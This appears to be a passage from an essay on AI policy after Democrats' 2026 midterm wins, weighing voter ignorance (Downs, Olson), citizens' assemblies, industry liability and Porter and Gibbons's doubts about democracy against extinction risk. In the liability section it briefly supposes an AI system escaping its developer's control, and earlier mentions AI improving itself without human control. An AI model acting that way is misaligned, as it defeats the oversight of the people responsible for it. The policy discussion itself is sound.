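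Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Opinions differ on how much AI contributed to their win. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", while Smith (2026) says in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue.

AI soon became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a Senate committee on AI and outside evaluation of AI systems, and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human control. Within days,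 Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

At most 56 Democratic senators will choose their leader, so each could realistically decide the contest. Downs's reason for staying ignorant doesn't apply to them, and candidates have to take even one senator's worries seriously. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI law will need Republican support as well as the president's signature.

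### Whether the alarm will fade

In 1957, Downs explained why voters stay ignorant. His 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* explains why they lose interest in problems they have noticed, describing a five-stage "issue-attention cycle."

At first, only experts and campaigners worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third stage, they realize how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause. Some become discouraged or bored, others feel threatened, and attention gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and laws created during the alarm may still be useful.

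Downs thought this was most likely to happen when a problem hurts only a minority at any one time, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many people, and when it stops being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions, since few people have yet suffered serious harm from it and many use it or own shares in companies that make it. It may not meet the third, because new systems keep appearing and each one could alarm people again.

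The events of autumn 2026 look like the second stage, with sudden fear in September and politicians promising quick action by November. The third may follow soon. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms, and people whose pensions shrink may become less keen on strict rules.

After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of forums with AI executives and critics. In May 2024, he and three other senators published a plan for AI policy, but Congress did not pass a general AI safety law.

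However, Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most other problems. Pollution is easy to see and harms nearly everyone, and politicians can blame it on a few rich companies. Politicians can blame AI companies just as easily, but nobody can see the risk of extinction. Data centers are visible, so opposition to them may outlast fear of losing control of AI.

If Downs is right, the most useful thing legislators can do while people are alarmed is create an institution that will keep working after the alarm fades. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, when concern about pollution was at its height, and the agency has lasted for decades since. A permanent committee or testing agency for AI could do the same, whereas hearings and emergency resolutions would have little lasting effect.

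### Laws that few voters asked for

Governments have also acted on dangers that influenced hardly anyone's vote. A small group of astronomers argued for years for a search for large near-Earth asteroids, a possible cause of human extinction. In 1998, with encouragement from Congress, NASA set out to find 90 percent of those at least a kilometer across. It reached that goal in about 2011, and the search cost around $4 million a year for most of that time.

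Public interest helped the astronomers somewhat, since a comet had struck Jupiter in 1994 and two films about impacts came out in 1998. More importantly, the search was cheap and no industry stood to lose from it, whereas safety rules for AI could cost some very large companies a lot of money.

Reformers have occasionally beaten that kind of opposition too. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book accusing carmakers of neglecting safety, and General Motors hired detectives to investigate him. In 1966 the company's president had to apologize to a Senate subcommittee, and Congress passed a car safety law later that year. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for cases like this, in which someone mobilizes support for a policy that benefits many people slightly and costs a few people a lot. Such campaigns often depend on a scandal, which makes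 them hard to plan.

AI policy has produced similar surprises. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after state officials in both parties objected. California passed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models that September, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter one, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Most voters weren't following any of this. The Trump administration's export-control directive of June 2026 didn't need a vote in Congress.

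These cases count against a strong reading of Olson, in which the side with concentrated interests always wins. Public opinion may still have mattered. Polls had found that most people wanted regulation, and senators may have known that a vote for the ban would look bad if an opponent brought it up.

A small group of voters can also have a large effect if they choose candidates based on AI policy. Graham lost in South Carolina by 4.4 percentage points, so she would have won if just over 2.2 percent of voters had switched to her. American gun owners have often defeated restrictions that most people say they support, partly because more gun owners than supporters of the restrictions vote on that issue alone. But voters who worry about AI could have the same influence only if they were willing to abandon their usual party and politicians knew it.

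### Paying some citizens to study

If people stay ignorant because they gain too little from learning, a government can pay them to study. Paying every American adult $600 for twenty hours of study would cost roughly $156 billion, while paying only 500 adults would cost $300,000, about half of what Leading the Future spent on Flint in Montana.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls bring together randomly chosen people, usually selected so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Participants read balanced material, question experts from different sides and discuss the subject in small groups. An assembly then writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers ask participants the same questions before and after to see how their opinions have changed. Participants have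 more reason to think carefully than voters do, because each opinion is one of a few hundred rather than one of millions.

In March 2024, Taiwan asked a group of citizens what online platforms should do about investment fraud, a problem that AI had made worse. Fraudsters were using fake videos of celebrities to advertise investments. The digital ministry texted invitations to random phone numbers, and about 450 people who together resembled the population discussed the question in small online groups. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says more than 85 percent supported a package of measures that included making platforms liable for losses from unverified advertisements. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar rules.

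The participants reached broad agreement in a day, and the law followed within four months. But people were already angry about fraud, so the legislature might have acted anyway. Fraud is also a much easier subject than extinction, because participants could see who was losing money and how.

Elsewhere, politicians have decided how much an assembly achieves. Ireland's government held a referendum on abortion after an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the law, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in 2018. President Macron of France promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of the proposals.

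An assembly on AI would face the same risk. Only its members would have studied the question, and millions of other people would have little reason to punish a politician for ignoring the result. The assembly would help most if those people treated its conclusion as good free information, in Downs's sense. It could also correct a false impression that the public is calm, because people who hear that 500 ordinary people became worried after a week of study may find it easier to admit that they are worried too.

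### Rewards for joining

Olson's answer to free riding was to offer "selective incentives", benefits that only members can have. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau partly for its cheap insurance, and doctors joined the American Medical Association for its journal and help with malpractice suits. The organizations used members' fees to lobby for policies that also benefited farmers and doctors who hadn't joined.

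An association for people whose jobs AI threatens could work in the same way. It might offer retraining, legal advice and unemployment insurance, and spend part of its income on lobbying for AI safety. Workers would join for the insurance, so the association wouldn't have to persuade them that their fees would reduce the risk of extinction.

But people who join for insurance may not share the leaders' aims, or even know them. An association of worried workers would probably lobby to protect jobs before lobbying for control of advanced AI. Its leaders could spend money on extinction risk only as long as members didn't object.

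Some people join groups for the company rather than for money or services. A small group of friends can notice when someone stops coming, which makes free riding uncomfortable. Many environmental groups have also survived for decades on donations from people who get little more than a magazine in return. Critics of Olson often cite these groups as evidence that he underestimated conviction as a motive.

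### Bodies that learn on the public's behalf

Millions of people don't need to study AI if they can rely on a competent body to do it. Senator Hickenlooper's office and Van Hollen propose such bodies, in the form of committees and independent evaluators.

Congress once had such a body for technology in general, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it founded in 1972 to advise its members. The office published hundreds of studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Some members found its work slow or biased, and it was also easy to cut because few voters knew it existed. An office that lets the public ignore an issue can therefore end up with no one to defend it. Fees from AI companies would give an AI office a steadier income, but the companies might then gain influence over it.

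The public would also need to trust the body, and people trust scientists less than they did in 2020. Observers chosen at random from the public could help if they were free to attend the evaluators' meetings and publish their own accounts.

### Making harm costly to those who cause it

Liability, by contrast, doesn't depend on what citizens know. If companies have to pay for the harm their systems do, they have a financial reason to study the danger themselves. In Leigh's terms, this brings the private benefit of safety closer to its social benefit. Van Hollen's plan would make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella.

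Legal liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to sue it. If a company worth $1 trillion has a new system with a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. The company can expect to pay only $1 billion of that.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested a partial solution in 2024. Courts would add punitive damages to smaller accidents when the same failure could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did $100 million of damage, and such an escape had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages. Weil would also require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a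 reason to check the companies' safety.

A jury would have difficulty choosing a probability such as one in 10,000, because experts disagree about these probabilities by far more than a factor of ten. Some failures might also happen without smaller accidents to warn of them. And legislators would probably have to pass the rule over the objections of the companies it would cost most, the groups that Olson expects to be well organized.

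### Whether voter ignorance counts against democracy

All these remedies keep elections as they are. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, however, Porter and Gibbons suggest that voters' ignorance, the comforting beliefs that Caplan describes, and politicians' focus on the next election give us reason to doubt that democracy is always the best system for preventing extinction.

Porter and Gibbons begin from a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or generation. Rawls believed these people would insist on equal political rights, including one vote per person. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also want earlier generations to have kept humanity alive, and so would hesitate to rule out every other system in advance, in case one did this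 better.

They defend an alternative called "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems while keeping freedom of conscience, fair opportunities and Rawls's other protections. One society might give more political power to knowledgeable citizens (epistocracy). Another might choose its legislators by lot, so they never have to think about reelection.

They claim only that nobody knows democracy is the best system for handling existential risk, not that it does worse than the alternatives. They compare this to betting on a race after seeing only one of the horses. If that horse is limping, you have reason to doubt that it will win, even though the others could be in worse condition. They also accept that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, could justify requiring democracy.

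Defenders of democracy often answer that crowds can be wise even when their members aren't, as in the earlier example of 101 people judging a risk. Porter and Gibbons point out that this requires people to be right more often than not. If each of the 101 were right 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 percent of the time. Porter and Gibbons add that policies to reduce existential risk are rarely on the ballot anyway.

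Another reply is that existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than dictatorships. Porter and Gibbons answer that free speech, the rule of law and other liberal institutions may be the reason, and that we can learn little from dictatorships about systems that would keep those institutions. This is reasonable, but it leaves them with no working example of the systems they want to test.

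The experiments would also be hard to judge and to end. A country that avoids extinction for fifty years may just have been lucky, so Porter and Gibbons would have to judge systems by how well they handled other complex, long-term problems. If the results were poor, the people who had gained power from the experiment would have a say in whether to stop it. It would be much safer to start with an assembly that has a fixed term and no power to extend it.

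AI policy in 2026 is also hard to blame on voters. Most Americans wanted independent safety standards, but their representatives didn't pass them. Voters' ignorance may have contributed, because legislators expected no punishment for delay. But taking votes away from less informed people would not have made Congress more responsive to this majority. Porter and Gibbons add in a footnote that special interests often capture the winners of elections. Choosing legislators by lot might reduce that problem, since they would need no campaign money, but giving more votes to the well informed would not.

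In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) worry that a small group of experts and donors already has too much influence over how the world thinks about extinction. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", whose main beliefs are that humans could become much better kinds of beings, that we should maximize total well-being, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly.

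Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief. In another, 90 percent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. Much of the field's money came from a few billionaires. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by late 2021.

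People's beliefs about the best future affect which futures they count as disasters. On Bostrom's definition, a world in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never fulfill its potential. Many people would be delighted with such a world, but someone who accepts the definition might take great risks to speed up technology. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify dangerous emergency powers. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best, to include people with more varied views, and to let the public help decide policy through deliberation.

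Critics can reply that an unpopular belief may still be true, which Cremer and Kemp accept. A more practical objection is that the public might give extinction less attention than the field does, as Coleman and colleagues' rankings suggest. If the experts are right about the danger, following public opinion could make everyone less safe. Cremer and Kemp can answer that they want deliberation rather than government by poll, and Schubert and colleagues' experiments suggest that people judge extinction quite differently when they think about the future.

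The two papers' proposals overlap. Porter and Gibbons discuss six democratic reforms and suspect that the two using randomly chosen legislative bodies would do most against ignorance and irrationality. Such bodies are also a natural form of the deliberation that Cremer and Kemp recommend. Porter and Gibbons think a body that screened out especially ignorant people might do better, but Cremer and Kemp would object that screening makes it less representative.

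A government could give the same AI question to two groups of citizens, one chosen at random from the whole population and the other chosen at random from those who passed a test. After spending equal time with the same experts, both groups would forecast events over the next two years, such as how many serious AI accidents companies will report. If the screened group forecast no better, the government would have little reason to exclude anyone. If it did much better, the government could ask it for forecasts and still let the random group decide how much risk is acceptable, since passing a test doesn't entitle anyone to make that choice for everyone else.
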